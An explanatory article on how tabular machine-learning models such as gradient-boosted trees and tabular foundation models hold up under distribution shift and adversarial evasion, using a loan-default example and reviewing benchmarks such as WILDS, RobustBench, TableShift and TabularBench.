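# Robustness of tabular models to distribution shift and adversarial attack, and how to benchmark it fairly

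## What do distribution shift and adversarial attack mean for a table of data?

In tabular data, each row describes one case, such as a borrower, a patient or a network connection, and each column holds one feature with its own type and unit. Organisations train models on such tables to predict outcomes they do not yet know, such as whether a borrower will repay or a patient will return to hospital. A model can score well on rows like those in its training data but much worse in use, for two reasons. The people or events that the rows describe may have changed, which is called distribution shift, or somebody may have altered a row to change the model's decision, which is called an adversarial attack. Robustness is the degree to which a model keeps its accuracy in either case.

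### A loan table

When a loan application arrives, a lender wants to predict whether the borrower will default. The rows below are invented, but their incomes, loan amounts and interest rates are the median, upper quartile and lower quartile that *Adversarial Training for Tabular Credit Scoring* (Niewzwaag, Veth and colleagues, 2026) reports for about 396,000 loans from Lending Club, an American lending platform.

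| Income ($) | Loan amount ($) | Term (months) | Interest rate (%) | Monthly instalment ($) | Employment type | State | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 64,000 | 12,000 | 36 | 13.33 | 406 | salaried | Ohio | repaid |
| 90,000 | 20,000 | 60 | 16.49 | 492 | self-employed | Texas | defaulted |
| 45,000 | 8,000 | 36 | 10.49 | 260 | (missing) | Nevada | repaid |

The first seven columns are the input, X, and the last is the label, Y. The model turns X into a probability of default, and the lender refuses the loan if that probability exceeds a threshold (0.5 here, for simplicity). Research versions of the task are larger. *TabularBench* (2024), a benchmark of attacks on tabular models, derived 47 inputs from 151 Lending Club columns. It kept only loans that had been fully paid, labeled 0, or written off, labeled 1.

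There is no single sense in which two rows of such a table are "close", because the columns hold different kinds of values. *Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent* (2026) contrasts this with a greyscale image, where every input number is a pixel intensity. In the loan table, adding 1 to a cell could mean a dollar of income or a whole percentage point of interest. Adding 1 to the state is meaningless, and adding 1 to a 36-month term gives a term that may not be on offer.

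The columns of a table also have no natural order. Shuffling the pixel columns of an image ruins it, but moving income to the far right of a loan table loses no information. *Representation Learning for Tabular Data* (Jiang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) gives this as one reason why neural networks designed to exploit spatial structure have struggled with tables. It also notes that the area around a damaged patch in an image helps to fill it in, while a table offers less help with a missing cell. Missing cells are common. In the Lending Club data of Niewzwaag and colleagues, the number of mortgage accounts is missing for 9.5% of loans. *Deep Learning within Tabular Data* (2025) points out that a missing value can itself be informative. For example, an applicant who leaves the employment field blank may have no job.

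Finally, a table contains only what someone chose to record. Gardner, Popović and Schmidt (2023), in *Benchmarking Distribution Shift in Tabular Data with TableShift*, observe that tables tend to hold features extracted from raw signals, such as counts of activities or coded answers to questions. The loan table has no column for illness, divorce or the finances of the applicant's employer, though any of these can determine whether the applicant repays the loan.

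### How a model turns a row into a prediction

Gradient-boosted trees, of which XGBoost, LightGBM and CatBoost are the common implementations, add up the outputs of many small decision trees. Each node of a tree compares one column with a threshold (is income below $50,000?) and sends the row left or right, until the row lands in a leaf that holds a number. The total score is

F(x) = f₀ + η · [f₁(x) + f₂(x) + … + f_K(x)],

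where f₀ is a base score that every row shares, f₁ to f_K are the trees, and η, the learning rate, shrinks each tree's contribution. Training adds one tree at a time, each fitted to what the earlier trees leave unexplained, as *Composite Quantile Regression With XGBoost Using the Novel Arctan Pinball Loss* (2024) sets out. If a fifth of all loans default, a natural base score is the log-odds of 0.2, about −1.39. Should three trees then contribute 0.45, −0.10 and 0.30, the total is −0.74, which corresponds to a default probability of 32%. Missing cells need no repair, because each node in *XGBoost* (2016) has a default direction, learned from the data, for rows that lack the value. The score stays flat between thresholds and jumps at them. An income far above any in the training data therefore gets the same treatment as the highest income there.

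A neural network for tables needs numbers on comparable scales. Niewzwaag and colleagues scaled every continuous column to the range 0 to 1, gave most of the categorical columns one 0/1 input per category, and filled or dropped the missing values. The network then passes the row through layers, each of which multiplies its inputs by learned weights and applies a simple non-linear function. Jiang and colleagues write the result as f(x) = Wᵀφ(x) + b, where the layers φ convert the row into a new list of numbers and a last linear step turns that list into a score. Training adjusts all the weights in small steps to reduce the error. Unlike a tree's score, the network's score varies continuously with the numeric inputs, so it has a slope to follow. Anyone who has the weights can use that slope to compute which small change to income would lower the predicted risk fastest.

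A lender using a tabular foundation model doesn't need to train it, because the developers have already trained the network on many tables, often artificial ones. The lender supplies its labelled loans together with the new application, and a single pass through the network estimates p(y | x, D), the probability of each outcome given the new row x and the labelled table D. *Joint Classification and Generation on Tabular Data* (2026) notes that this moves computation from training to prediction, and that the main computation grows with the square of the number of labelled rows.

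Prior Labs' *TabPFN-3.5* (2026) describes how one current model makes a prediction. The network encodes each cell by its standardised value, its rank among the training values in the same column, and whether it was missing. It then merges the cells into one vector per row. The new row "attends" to the training rows, which means that the network averages them, giving larger weights to better matches. The prediction comes from a similar weighting of their labels. In *Understanding the Surprising Generalization Properties of Tabular Foundation Models*, Shaheen, Ma and colleagues (2026) regard these models as largely a form of retrieval. In the loan case, that amounts to finding the relevant past borrowers and combining their loan outcomes.

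The order of a table's columns is meaningless, but *A Mechanistic Study of Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) reports that changing it can alter the predictions of TabPFNv2 and TabICLv2. The predictions of a third model, Mitra, change by no more than rounding error. By default, TabPFN-3.5 combines eight predictions, each from a differently permuted copy of the data.

None of the three model families is obsolete. Prior Labs, which sells a foundation model, reports that foundation models now lead the standard benchmarks with randomly split data. It also found that tuned neural networks are still ahead on very large tables and on tables where the test rows come from new groups or later dates.

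### When the population changes

Gardner and colleagues treat a dataset as a mixture of domains, a domain being an identifiable source of rows such as a state, a hospital or a year. Training rows come from the domains in one set of proportions and test rows from the same or other domains in another. Suppose that the lender trains on loans from Ohio, Texas and Nevada and sets some of them aside. Those held-back loans are in-distribution (ID) test rows. Loans from Florida, where the lender has just opened, are out-of-distribution (OOD). For one fixed model, the shift gap is

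shift gap = OOD score − ID score.

With an accuracy of 84% on the held-back loans and 78% in Florida, the gap is −6 percentage points. Both scores must come from rows not used in training. Otherwise, memorisation would inflate the ID score and make the gap look worse than it is.

Which rows make a fair test set depends on how the model will be used. *Beyond IID* (2026) describes two analysts with the same table of transactions. The analyst looking for fraud among past transactions can test on a random sample of them, but the one who has to stop fraud as it happens needs to test on transactions that come after the training data.

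To describe what has changed, it helps to split the joint distribution of inputs and outcomes in two:

P(X,Y) = P(X) · P(Y|X).

P(X) is how often each kind of application arrives, and P(Y|X) is how likely each outcome is for a given application.

Covariate shift is a change in P(X). Under the strict definition, which *Adjusted Count Quantification Learning on Graphs* (2025) uses, P(Y|X) does not change. Suppose 30% of borrowers with incomes under $50,000 default and 10% of the others do, and an advertising campaign raises the poorer group's share of applications from 25% to 75%. The overall default rate rises from 15% to 25%, although no individual has become riskier. If income group were the only information available, the most accurate rule both before and after the campaign would be to predict repayment for everyone, but its accuracy would fall from 85% to 75%. A shift gap of −10 points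 can thus appear even when the model uses the best possible rule, because the new population is harder to predict. Usually the model's risk estimates are also off, because a model fitted mainly to richer borrowers has little data on poorer ones.

Label shift is a change in P(Y), the overall frequency of each outcome. Under the strict definition, the mix of applications within each outcome, P(X|Y), must stay the same. A lender causes this kind of shift by training a model on a file that is half defaults and half repaid loans, then using it where only one loan in five defaults. Suppose one kind of application is twice as common among defaulters as among repayers. Two thirds of these applicants default in the balanced file, but only one third do in real use, so a model that still predicts two thirds refuses people it should accept. Gardner and colleagues use the term more loosely, for any change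 in P(Y), even if other things change too. By their definition, the advertising campaign also caused a label shift. The looser definition is more practical for real data because nobody can hold everything else constant.

Concept shift is a change in P(Y|X), which means that the same row now leads to a different expected outcome. Imagine that a large employer in Ohio closes. A salaried applicant there with an income of $64,000 asks for $12,000 over 36 months, as in the first row of the table, but the chance of default has risen from one in ten to three in ten, and nothing in the row shows it. More data from the old population would not help the lender. In *On the Need for a Language Describing Distribution Shifts*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2023) call this a Y|X-shift. They suspect that it is more common in tables than in images because the outcome of a loan or an illness also depends on things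 outside the table. People label a picture by looking at it, so the picture contains most of what determines the label. Liu and colleagues add that there may be a real trade-off, in which a model has to do worse on one population to do well on another.

Gardner and colleagues judge that almost every real-world shift mixes these three kinds of shift in unknown proportions. A recession, for example, changes who applies for credit, how many borrowers default, and how risky a given application is, all at the same time.

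### When someone changes the row

An evasion attack is a deliberate change to an input at prediction time, made to obtain a wrong prediction. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy from the US standards institute NIST, distinguishes evasion from poisoning, in which the attacker tampers with the training process, for instance by planting false training rows. In an evasion attack on a row x, the attacker searches an allowed set A(x) for another row x′ on which the model's decision is different.

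Suppose the model gives a self-employed applicant a default probability of 0.54, and the lender refuses the loan. The applicant can misstate income and employment type, but not the interest rate, which the lender sets, or the address, which the lender checks. Overstating income by $5,000 lowers the predicted probability to 0.52. Also claiming a salaried job lowers it to 0.48, and the lender approves the loan. The applicant's real income and job haven't changed, so the real risk hasn't either, and the approval counts as an error. Asking for a smaller loan would not be an attack, because the real risk may fall along with the predicted probability.

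A threat model states what the attacker knows, what they can change and what resources they have, such as a number of queries or a sum of money. White-box attackers have full knowledge of the system, black-box attackers can do little more than submit queries and read the answers, and grey-box attackers fall in between. Vassilev and colleagues, who draw these distinctions, regard black-box attacks as the most practical and white-box attacks as the way to test against the worst possible adversary. Niewzwaag and colleagues let the attacker change income, three measures of existing debt, the purpose of the loan and the postcode, and froze the rest. *A Unified Framework for Adversarial Attack and Defense in Constrained Feature Space* (Simonetto, Dyrmishi and colleagues, 2021) also caps the total distance between x and x′ and requires x′ to obey domain constraints, which are rules that every real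 row satisfies, such as the formula that ties the instalment to the amount, rate and term.

Natural shift and attack call for different averages. *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (2019) makes the distinction for images: robustness to random corruptions is an average-case measure, and adversarial robustness a worst-case one. Write [f(x) = y] for a quantity that is 1 when the prediction is right and 0 when it is wrong. Then

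accuracy under shift = average over test rows of [f(x) = y],

worst-case accuracy = average over test rows of the minimum, over x′ in A(x), of [f(x′) = y].

The second formula still averages over applicants, but it counts an applicant as correct only if no permitted change to the application makes the model wrong. For example, a model might refuse 990 of the 1,000 permitted versions of an application that should be refused, and approve the other 10. A random clerical error that produces one of these versions gets the loan approved 1% of the time, but an attacker who can try them all always succeeds. Researchers can't try every version of every row in practice, so they run a particular attack and report robust accuracy, the share of rows still classified correctly afterwards. If the attack misses all ten approved versions, this applicant is counted as correct, and the reported accuracy is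 higher than the true worst-case accuracy.

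## Why did the standard robustness benchmarks grow up around images?

If one researcher tests a model on new hospitals and another tests a different model on later years, nobody can tell which model is more robust. A benchmark fixes the data, the train-test split, the score and, for attacks, the threat model, so that only the models differ. The two best-known robustness benchmarks date from 2020: WILDS covers distribution shift and RobustBench covers adversarial attack. Neither includes a tabular dataset, although WILDS examined one closely before leaving it out.

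### WILDS

*WILDS* (Koh, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020) collects ten datasets. Six contain images (wildlife photographs, tissue slides, microscope pictures of cells, pictures of wheat fields and two sets of satellite images), two contain text (online comments and product reviews), one contains Python code and one contains molecules. Since four of the ten aren't image datasets, a narrow interest in images doesn't explain why WILDS has no tabular datasets.

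Every example in WILDS has an input, an outcome and a domain label. The domain is a hospital for the tissue slides, a camera for the wildlife photographs and a reviewer for the product reviews. The number of domains ranges from 5 hospitals to 120,084 molecular scaffolds. Five of the datasets test only on domains that are absent from training, as Florida was for the lender. Koh and colleagues call this domain generalisation. The online comments dataset tests for subpopulation shift instead. Every domain appears in training, and the score is the accuracy on the domain where the model does worst. A lender could do the same by training on all its states and reporting only the accuracy in the worst one. The other four datasets combine the two kinds of test. One set of satellite images, for example, has test images from later years and is scored on the worst region.

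A dataset had to meet three conditions. The task had to resemble a real use, and the training data had to give a model some chance of learning to cope with the shift, for instance by covering several labelled domains. The shift also had to substantially reduce a standard model's measured performance. On the tissue slides, accuracy was 93.2% on held-back slides from the training hospitals and 70.3% on slides from a new hospital, a drop of 22.9 percentage points. On the Python code, where the task is to complete method and class names, the drop was 7.5 points.

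Koh and colleagues took into account that a new domain may simply be harder. Wheat grows more densely in some regions than in others, and crowded wheat heads are difficult to tell apart even for a model that has seen them before. Where they had enough data, they therefore scored two models on the same test images. One had trained only on images from the original regions, and the other had also trained on some from the test regions. The first scored 49.6% and the second 63.3%, so unfamiliarity with the test regions lowered the score by 13.7 points.

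The lender could use the same check to interpret its results. In the earlier example, its model was 84% accurate in the familiar states and 78% accurate in Florida. If a model also trained on Florida loans reached only 78% there, the six-point gap would be due to Florida borrowers being harder to predict, and training on more states would not close it.

The datasets come with a package that loads them, a default model for each and a public leaderboard for new methods. Koh and colleagues also tried three training methods that use the domain labels to make a model more robust. The only large gain was on the online comments. Group DRO, which concentrates training on the domain with the highest error, raised the worst group's accuracy there from 56% to 70%.

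### The police table that WILDS left out

The table Koh and colleagues examined came from the New York City Police Department's "stop-and-frisk" programme. Each row describes a pedestrian stopped on suspicion of carrying a weapon. The inputs are 29 features from the officer's form, such as whether a radio call prompted the stop. The label is whether the pedestrian had a weapon, which was true in 3.5% of cases. Koh and colleagues wanted a realistic example of data from biased policing, and they stress that they oppose the programme.

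They trained logistic regression models on stops from 2009 and 2010 and tested them on stops from 2011 and 2012. They set the threshold so that the model flagged 60% of the people who had weapons, then measured precision, the share of flagged people who had one. Precision was 36% for white pedestrians, 18% for Hispanic pedestrians and 13.5% for Black pedestrians. Across boroughs, it ranged from 22% in Manhattan to 7.5% in the Bronx.

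These differences are large, but distribution shift did not appear to cause them. When Koh and colleagues trained a model only on Black pedestrians, using the same number of rows, precision for that group was 13.1%, slightly lower than before. A model trained only on the Bronx did no better there either. The worst-served groups were also not rare in the training data, since Black and Hispanic pedestrians made up more than 90% of the stops. Koh and colleagues suspect that the records for these groups are noisier, possibly because of biased policing, and that a better model might need features that are not on the form. Different base rates also contribute. Stopped Black pedestrians were only a fifth as likely as stopped white pedestrians to have a weapon, and precision tends to be lower for a rarer outcome when groups share a threshold.

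The tabular dataset failed a condition that every candidate had to meet. Datasets of driving photographs and Yelp reviews also failed it, so prejudice against tables is an unlikely explanation. But a benchmark made of datasets chosen because models do badly on them can't be used to estimate how often models do badly. The same is true of TableShift, the tabular benchmark by Gardner and colleagues, which includes only tasks on which well-tuned models had a statistically significant shift gap.

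### RobustBench

*RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) addresses a different problem. Researchers had published thousands of papers on adversarial examples, but many of the defences in them worked only against the attacks their inventors had tried. RobustBench therefore standardises the attack as well as the data.

The data are photographs from three standard collections: CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, whose small pictures fall into 10 and 100 classes, and the larger ImageNet. In the main CIFAR rankings, the attacker knows the whole model and may alter every colour value of every pixel, each by at most 8 steps on the usual scale from 0 to 255. With pixel values rescaled to lie between 0 and 1, the allowed set from the previous section becomes

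A(x) = { x′ : |x′ⱼ − xⱼ| ≤ 8/255 for every colour value j }.

The limit for ImageNet is 4/255. Another ranking limits the overall distance between the original and altered images, the square root of the summed squared changes, to 0.5. A third kind reports average accuracy on images with ordinary damage, such as noise, instead of attacks.

To search A(x), Croce and colleagues use AutoAttack, a fixed sequence of four attacks. Each one runs only on the images that the earlier ones failed to turn:

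1. Projected gradient descent follows the network's slope in small steps towards a higher error and returns to the allowed set whenever a step leaves it. The attack adjusts its own step size.
2. A second version of this attack uses a measure of error that stays the same if a defender merely rescales the network's outputs.
3. An attack called FAB looks for the smallest change that produces a particular wrong class.
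4. Square Attack uses no slopes at all. It tries random changes and keeps those that help.

The result of any particular attack is only an upper bound on the true worst-case accuracy. The inventors of one defence had reported a robust accuracy of 52.4%, but AutoAttack reduced it to 18.5%, and 30 restarts of Square Attack reduced it to 7.4%. Square Attack had done much better than the gradient attacks on this model, which is suspicious because an attacker who can see the gradients should have the advantage. AutoAttack now raises a warning whenever Square Attack lowers robust accuracy by more than 0.2 points beyond what the gradient attacks achieved.

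Croce and colleagues also exclude models whose gradient with respect to the input is generally zero, models that make random choices while predicting, and models that solve an optimisation problem for every prediction. They believe such designs usually obstruct gradient attacks without making the model much more robust, and that no standard attack tests them reliably. Qualifying models can go into a "model zoo", a collection of trained networks that anyone can download. It held more than 80 models when the paper appeared, and researchers use it to test new attacks and compare defences.

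The main CIFAR-10 ranking on the RobustBench website lists 98 defended models. The top model, from *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024), has an ordinary accuracy of 93.68% and a robust accuracy of 73.71%. An undefended network on the same list classifies 94.78% of untouched images correctly, but none after the attack. The best robust accuracy in the ranking that Croce and colleagues printed in their paper was 66.56%. RobustBench's CIFAR-100 ranking has 38 entries, with a best robust accuracy of 42.66%.

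Even with a standard attack, the order at the top depends on which other attacks have been tried. The MeanSparse model scores 75.28% against AutoAttack alone, more than the leader, but a further attack reduced this to 73.10%, so the RobustBench website ranks it second. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) uses only the AutoAttack scores and therefore describes MeanSparse as the most robust. It counts 186 defended models across four rankings, the newest of them from 2024. RobustBench remains the standard reference, but competition on it has slowed or moved elsewhere.

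### Why tables were hard to use for shift

Tables are common in business and government, but many of them describe people, and Gardner and colleagues point out that researchers can't scrape personal records from the internet as they did images and text. Koh and colleagues met the same obstacle when they looked for data in other fields. Privacy law often prevents hospitals from sharing records, and the only prominent exception Koh and colleagues found among benchmarks built on such records was the MIMIC database. In education, student privacy and the commercial ownership of large tests limited what they could use. Rubachev, Kartashev and colleagues (2024) note in *TabReD* that companies' feature-rich tables are often proprietary too.

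Koh and colleagues also found that the public tables usually used in algorithmic fairness research were small or artificial. COMPAS, which covers defendants' risk of reoffending, has only a few thousand rows, and a simple logistic regression does about as well on it as a commercial system. The widely used Adult dataset is used to predict whether someone earns more than $50,000, which doesn't correspond to any decision people need a model to make.

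This is good evidence that access was a problem, because the people who built the benchmarks describe running into it, but access can't be the whole explanation. The police table was public and had hundreds of thousands of rows. Three years after WILDS, Gardner and colleagues assembled 15 tasks from sources open to researchers, including health surveys, hospital records and credit files. They could do so because they went back to the raw sources, which often still contained the information needed to define a shift.

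In the prepared datasets that researchers normally download, it often had not. Rubachev and colleagues audited 100 datasets from earlier tabular benchmarks, looking at where each came from and how researchers split it. They found:

| Finding | Datasets, out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Some form of data leak | 11 |
| Synthetic, or of untraceable origin | 13 |
| Not inherently tabular, such as flattened images | 25 |
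| No such problem, but collected over time and so possibly drifting | 53 |
| Timestamps available for a temporal split | 15 |

A leak makes the task easier in testing than in use, for example because near-copies of training rows appear among the test rows. Well-known datasets on electricity prices and bicycle hire had leaks. The last two lines matter most for distribution shift. At least 38 of the 53 datasets that may drift no longer had dates, so researchers could not train on earlier rows and test on later ones. Eight of the 15 datasets with timestamps came from TableShift, a benchmark built for distribution shift. Rubachev and colleagues judged that 12 of the 36 datasets in TabZilla, a popular collection, needed a temporal split and that none of the 12 allowed one.

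Rubachev and colleagues inferred that the 53 datasets might drift from how the data were collected, and did not measure a loss on each. They also counted only timestamps, though they remark that other information needed for a suitable split is often missing. Even so, the audit documents a direct obstacle to using the WILDS format, which requires a domain for every example. A file that has lost its dates, hospitals or customer numbers can't provide one.

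Tables also take more work to prepare than images. Almost any vision model takes a photograph as a grid of numbers, but with a table, someone has to establish which numbers are quantities and which are codes for categories, what each code means and how to treat missing cells. Gardner and colleagues built one task, predicting sepsis in hospital patients, from more than 40,000 files. Another, on lead in children's blood, joined nearly 100 files with different features. They wrote a software package to make the steps repeatable. But Koh and colleagues also substantially modified most of the ten datasets in WILDS. Preprocessing makes a tabular benchmark laborious to build, but nobody has shown that this work delayed one.

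A benchmark should also be solvable, but Koh and colleagues observe that many shifts in medicine are concept shifts, such as a new clinical procedure or a new definition of a diagnosis, for which older data may not prepare a model. If such shifts are common in tables, requiring solvable shifts will tend to exclude tabular datasets, even when the performance losses are real.

### Why pixel attacks do not carry over to rows

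An attack benchmark has to ensure that the attacker's change doesn't alter the correct answer. Croce and colleagues limit pixel changes to amounts small enough that the correct class should not change, and anyone can check this by looking at the picture. People can't tell from a loan application whether the borrower will repay, and a higher income on the form may be a lie or a real raise that could change the correct answer.

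This explanation accounts for attack benchmarks but not shift benchmarks. WILDS includes labels that people can't tell from the input, such as the result of a laboratory test on a molecule or the wealth of an area in a satellite image. Measured outcomes are enough for these labels because the test examples are real and unaltered.

The lack of a common scale is a better-documented obstacle. A limit of 8/255 allows the same change to every pixel in every photograph. Suppose a lender rescales each column of the loan table to run from 0 to 1 and applies the same limit, about 3.1% of the range. If incomes run from zero to $1 million, the attacker may add about $31,000, almost half the income of the first borrower in the example table. If loan amounts run from $1,000 to $40,000, the attacker may change the amount by about $1,200. If a single applicant with an income of $10 million is added to the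 table, the attacker may add ten times as much to every applicant's income.

*TabAttackBench* (He, Ouyang and colleagues, 2025) lists nine earlier attack benchmarks. Six use images, and the others use graphs, time series, and questions about pictures. He, Ouyang and colleagues argue that the usual measures of distance suit images, where a small change is invisible, and that a changed value in a table is easy to spot. It is harder to spot without the original, though, and a loan officer sees only the altered application. *TabAttackBench* measures four things besides an attack's success: how far the row moved, how many features changed, how unusual the new row is for the dataset, and whether the attack changed features that normally vary little.

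For some time, researchers studying tabular robustness borrowed from computer vision. *Investigating Imperceptibility of Adversarial Attacks on Tabular Data* (2024) reports no known benchmark of attacks on tables, so its authors searched image benchmarks for attacks they could adapt. Their selection criteria excluded two leading attacks designed for tables.

Rules that relate one column to another also make tabular benchmarks harder to build. Simonetto, Ghamizi and Cordy (2024) explain in *Tabular Bench* that a gradient attack can easily produce a row that breaks such a rule, and a lender's checks would reject that row before the model made a decision. A benchmark therefore needs datasets whose rules are written down or can be derived from the feature definitions. After an extensive search, Simonetto and colleagues found only five public datasets that met this and their other criteria, covering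 credit scoring, botnet traffic, malware, phishing URLs and survival in intensive care.

The last obstacle is the kind of model people use on tables. A gradient-boosted tree model's score is constant between thresholds, so its gradient is zero almost everywhere. Croce and colleagues wrote their rule against zero gradients with image defences in mind, especially those that round off the input, and they do not discuss trees. But applied literally, the rule would exclude XGBoost, LightGBM and CatBoost. Three of AutoAttack's four attacks rely on gradients, so only Square Attack could still search for adversarial inputs to these models.

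None of this matters for measuring a shift gap, which requires only predictions, not gradients. Gardner and colleagues tested boosted trees and neural networks side by side without difficulty. The problem remains for attacks on tabular models, as TabularBench includes only neural networks. Simonetto and colleagues defend the choice by reporting that these networks perform about as well as XGBoost on their five tasks. That may be true of ordinary accuracy, but it doesn't show an organisation that uses XGBoost how well its own model would withstand an attack.

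### Did missing benchmarks hold back the research?

Simonetto and colleagues propose a different kind of cause, hypothesising that research on attacks against tabular models lagged partly because there was no standard benchmark. They don't test this hypothesis, but it is reasonable, because a common benchmark makes results comparable and gives newcomers a place to start. *Beyond IID* credits TabReD with enabling later work on data that change over time, which is consistent with the hypothesis.

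The history of image research suggests that a large body of work can also lead to benchmarks. More than 3,000 papers on adversarial examples already existed when Croce and colleagues built RobustBench, which they did because so many of the published defences were unreliable. Koh and colleagues likewise drew on a long list of earlier datasets with artificial shifts, such as recoloured digits and photographs with added noise. In both cases a large field came first, and its disagreements created the demand for a standard. Far fewer people worked on the robustness of tabular models, so there was less to standardise. The lack of a benchmark probably prolonged the lag in tabular research, but it is unlikely to have started it.

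The documented obstacles to tabular shift benchmarks were restricted access to data and lost dates or domain labels. For attack benchmarks, they were mainly the lack of a common scale across columns, the rules that link columns, and the attacks' reliance on gradients. No source measures how much each obstacle contributed, and a determined group might have been able to build a tabular version of WILDS in 2020.

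### The tabular benchmarks that exist now

Several groups have since built benchmarks that include tabular data. In the list below, the figures for Shifts come from Gardner and colleagues, and those for Wild-Time and Wild-Tab come from Rubachev and colleagues.

| Benchmark | Year | What it tests | Size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shifts | 2021 | Shift | 5 tasks with its successor, Shifts 2.0; 2 are tabular |
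| Wild-Time | 2022 | Shift over time | 5 datasets; tables are not the focus |
| TableShift | 2023 | Shift between domains | 15 tasks |
| Wild-Tab | 2023 | Shift between domains | 3 datasets |
| TabReD | 2024 | Shift over time | 8 datasets, with 20,000 to 10.6 million rows |
| TabularBench | 2024 | Attack | 5 datasets, more than 200 models |
| TabAttackBench | 2025 | Attack | 11 datasets, 5 attacks, 4 models |
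| BeyondArena | 2026 | Random, temporal and grouped splits | 142 datasets, 11 models |

Three more belong to the same family. Folktables (2021) draws on US census surveys. WhyShift (2023) is by Liu and colleagues, whose account of concept shift appeared in the previous section. TabFSBench (2025) deals with feature shift.

Tabular benchmarks for distribution shift have largely caught up with image benchmarks in the data they offer. TableShift alone has more tasks than WILDS has datasets, and TabReD supplies the timestamps that older collections lacked. Grouped splits took longest. According to *Beyond IID*, which introduces BeyondArena, no benchmark was dedicated to tabular deep learning on grouped data before 2026. Adoption is harder to judge. Prior Labs reported BeyondArena results for its TabPFN-3.5 model within about three months, but its staff had helped write the benchmark, and the company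 departed slightly from the benchmark's procedure for grouped data. Wider use by developers with no stake in BeyondArena would be better evidence that the field has a common standard.

Attack benchmarks for tabular models are further behind. TabularBench arrived four years after RobustBench and copies much of its design, including the leaderboard and the model zoo. It has about 200 models, more than the 186 that Bunzel counted on RobustBench, but the comparison overstates its progress. The RobustBench rankings gather defences from many independent, competing research groups, whereas Simonetto and colleagues trained the initial TabularBench models themselves. Croce and colleagues hoped that outside experts would extend RobustBench to fields such as malware detection, where the data are often tables, but the rankings that Bunzel examined in 2026 still covered only images.

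## How much accuracy do tabular models lose when the population changes?

The loss ranges from nothing to nearly all of a model's accuracy, depending on the table and on how the test population differs. Gardner and colleagues made the first large set of measurements with TableShift, a benchmark of 15 yes-or-no prediction tasks built from tables of about 8,000 to 5.9 million rows. They compared 19 methods: boosted trees, neural networks, and training procedures meant to make a model more robust.

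### The TableShift gaps

For each task, Gardner and colleagues set aside one or more domains as the OOD test set. They then tuned each method by trying 100 combinations of settings, such as the learning rate or tree depth. They kept the combination that was most accurate on a validation set of ID rows, and scored it on fresh ID rows and on the OOD rows. They didn't use any OOD rows for tuning. Likewise, the lender from the earlier examples can't tune on Florida loans before it opens in Florida, because it doesn't have any.

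The table below gives the gap for seven of the tasks. Each figure is for a tuned XGBoost or LightGBM model, whichever did better on the validation rows.

| Task | Outcome to predict | What separates training rows from OOD rows | Positive labels, ID → OOD | Shift gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ASSISTments | A pupil's next answer on a tutoring website is correct | School | 69.5% → 43.7% | −34.5 |
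| HELOC | Repayment of a credit line secured on a home | An outside agency's risk estimate, split at 63 | 25.5% → 56.9% | −22.6 |
| Public Health Insurance | Coverage of people with low incomes | Disability | 22.4% → 63.6% | −14.5 |
| Hospital Readmission | A diabetic patient returns within 30 days | Source of admission | 41.6% → 49.4% | −5.9 |
| Childhood Lead | Raised level of lead in the blood | Household poverty | 2.9% → 8.0% | −5.1 |
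| Voting | Voted in a US presidential election | Region | 80.4% → 75.4% | −2.6 |
| Income | Earns at least $56,000 | Region | 32.1% → 39.8% | −1.3 |

Over all 15 tasks, the median gap is −5.1 points. The mean is −8.4, because a few very large losses pull it down.

The largest loss is on the tutoring website data. LightGBM, trained on answers from about 700 schools, was right 93.6% of the time on held-out answers from those schools but only 59.1% of the time in ten other schools. Pupils in those ten schools got 56.3% of the questions wrong, so always predicting that the pupil would answer incorrectly would have been almost as accurate as the model. Ten schools is a small sample, so another ten might have given a very different figure.

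For some of the other tasks, the gap hardly depends on what the model learned. In the Childhood Lead task, a model has to identify children with raised lead levels from a questionnaire. All twelve methods that Gardner and colleagues tried on it were 97.1% accurate on ID rows and 92.0% accurate on OOD rows. Predicting a normal level for every child gives exactly the same scores, because 2.9% of the ID children and 8.0% of the OOD children have raised levels. The gap of −5.1 points is the difference between these two percentages. Such a rule finds no cases in either population, so its drop in accuracy doesn't make it any less useful for screening. The sepsis task, with a gap of −6.1 points, has almost the same problem, since eleven of the twelve methods match the scores of a rule that never predicts sepsis.

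The HELOC gap is also poor evidence about a working credit model, even though HELOC is the task closest to the loan example. The task has only 2,220 training rows, and eight of the twelve methods, including XGBoost, scored 74.5% on ID rows and 43.1% on OOD rows, which is what a model gets by giving every applicant the same answer. The gap of −22.6 in the table matches LightGBM, which did worse than that constant answer in both populations (64.7% on ID rows and 42.1% on OOD rows). CatBoost did learn something that carried over, with 72.7% accuracy on ID rows and 58.2% on OOD rows.

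Gardner and colleagues found a correlation of about 0.7 between the size of the gap and the amount of label shift, which they measured as the squared difference between the two populations' shares of positive labels. The four tasks with the most label shift also have the four largest gaps: the first three in the table and College Scorecard (−11.2), where the model predicts which colleges have low completion rates. Some of this correlation is arithmetic, because if a model always gives the same answer, as on Childhood Lead, its gap equals the change in how often that answer is right. So we can't tell from the correlation how much of the loss label shift causes in models that do use their inputs.

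### Which models did best

To compare methods across tasks, Gardner and colleagues divided each method's out-of-distribution (OOD) accuracy by the best OOD accuracy any method reached on the same task, then averaged the results. CatBoost scored highest at 99.4%, followed by FT-Transformer, a neural network for tables, at 96.8%. XGBoost and LightGBM both scored 96.4%, and a plain neural network scored 96.1%. One of the robust training methods scored lowest, at 87.6%. No method consistently beat tuned boosted trees. Methods that were more accurate on in-distribution rows also tended to be more accurate on OOD rows.

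CatBoost's lead over the other boosted trees is less reliable than it looks. More than half of its advantage over XGBoost comes from HELOC, where XGBoost made the same prediction for everyone. The models' averages also cover different sets of tasks. For example, FT-Transformer has no results on the two intensive care tasks because their tables have too many columns for it.

### Tasks chosen because models failed on them

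TableShift includes only tasks with a shift gap, so its average loss is not what an organisation should expect. The choice of splits also favoured large losses. Where a table had an obvious split that matched a real situation, Gardner and colleagues used it if tuned XGBoost and LightGBM models lost at least one point. Where a table had no such split, they chose a plausible variable, held out each of its values in turn, and kept the split with the largest loss. This is how they chose emergency-room patients as the out-of-distribution group for Hospital Readmission. For sepsis, they first trained on one hospital and tested on another, but the tuned models showed no gap. The published task instead trains on patients' first 47 hours in intensive care and tests on later hours.

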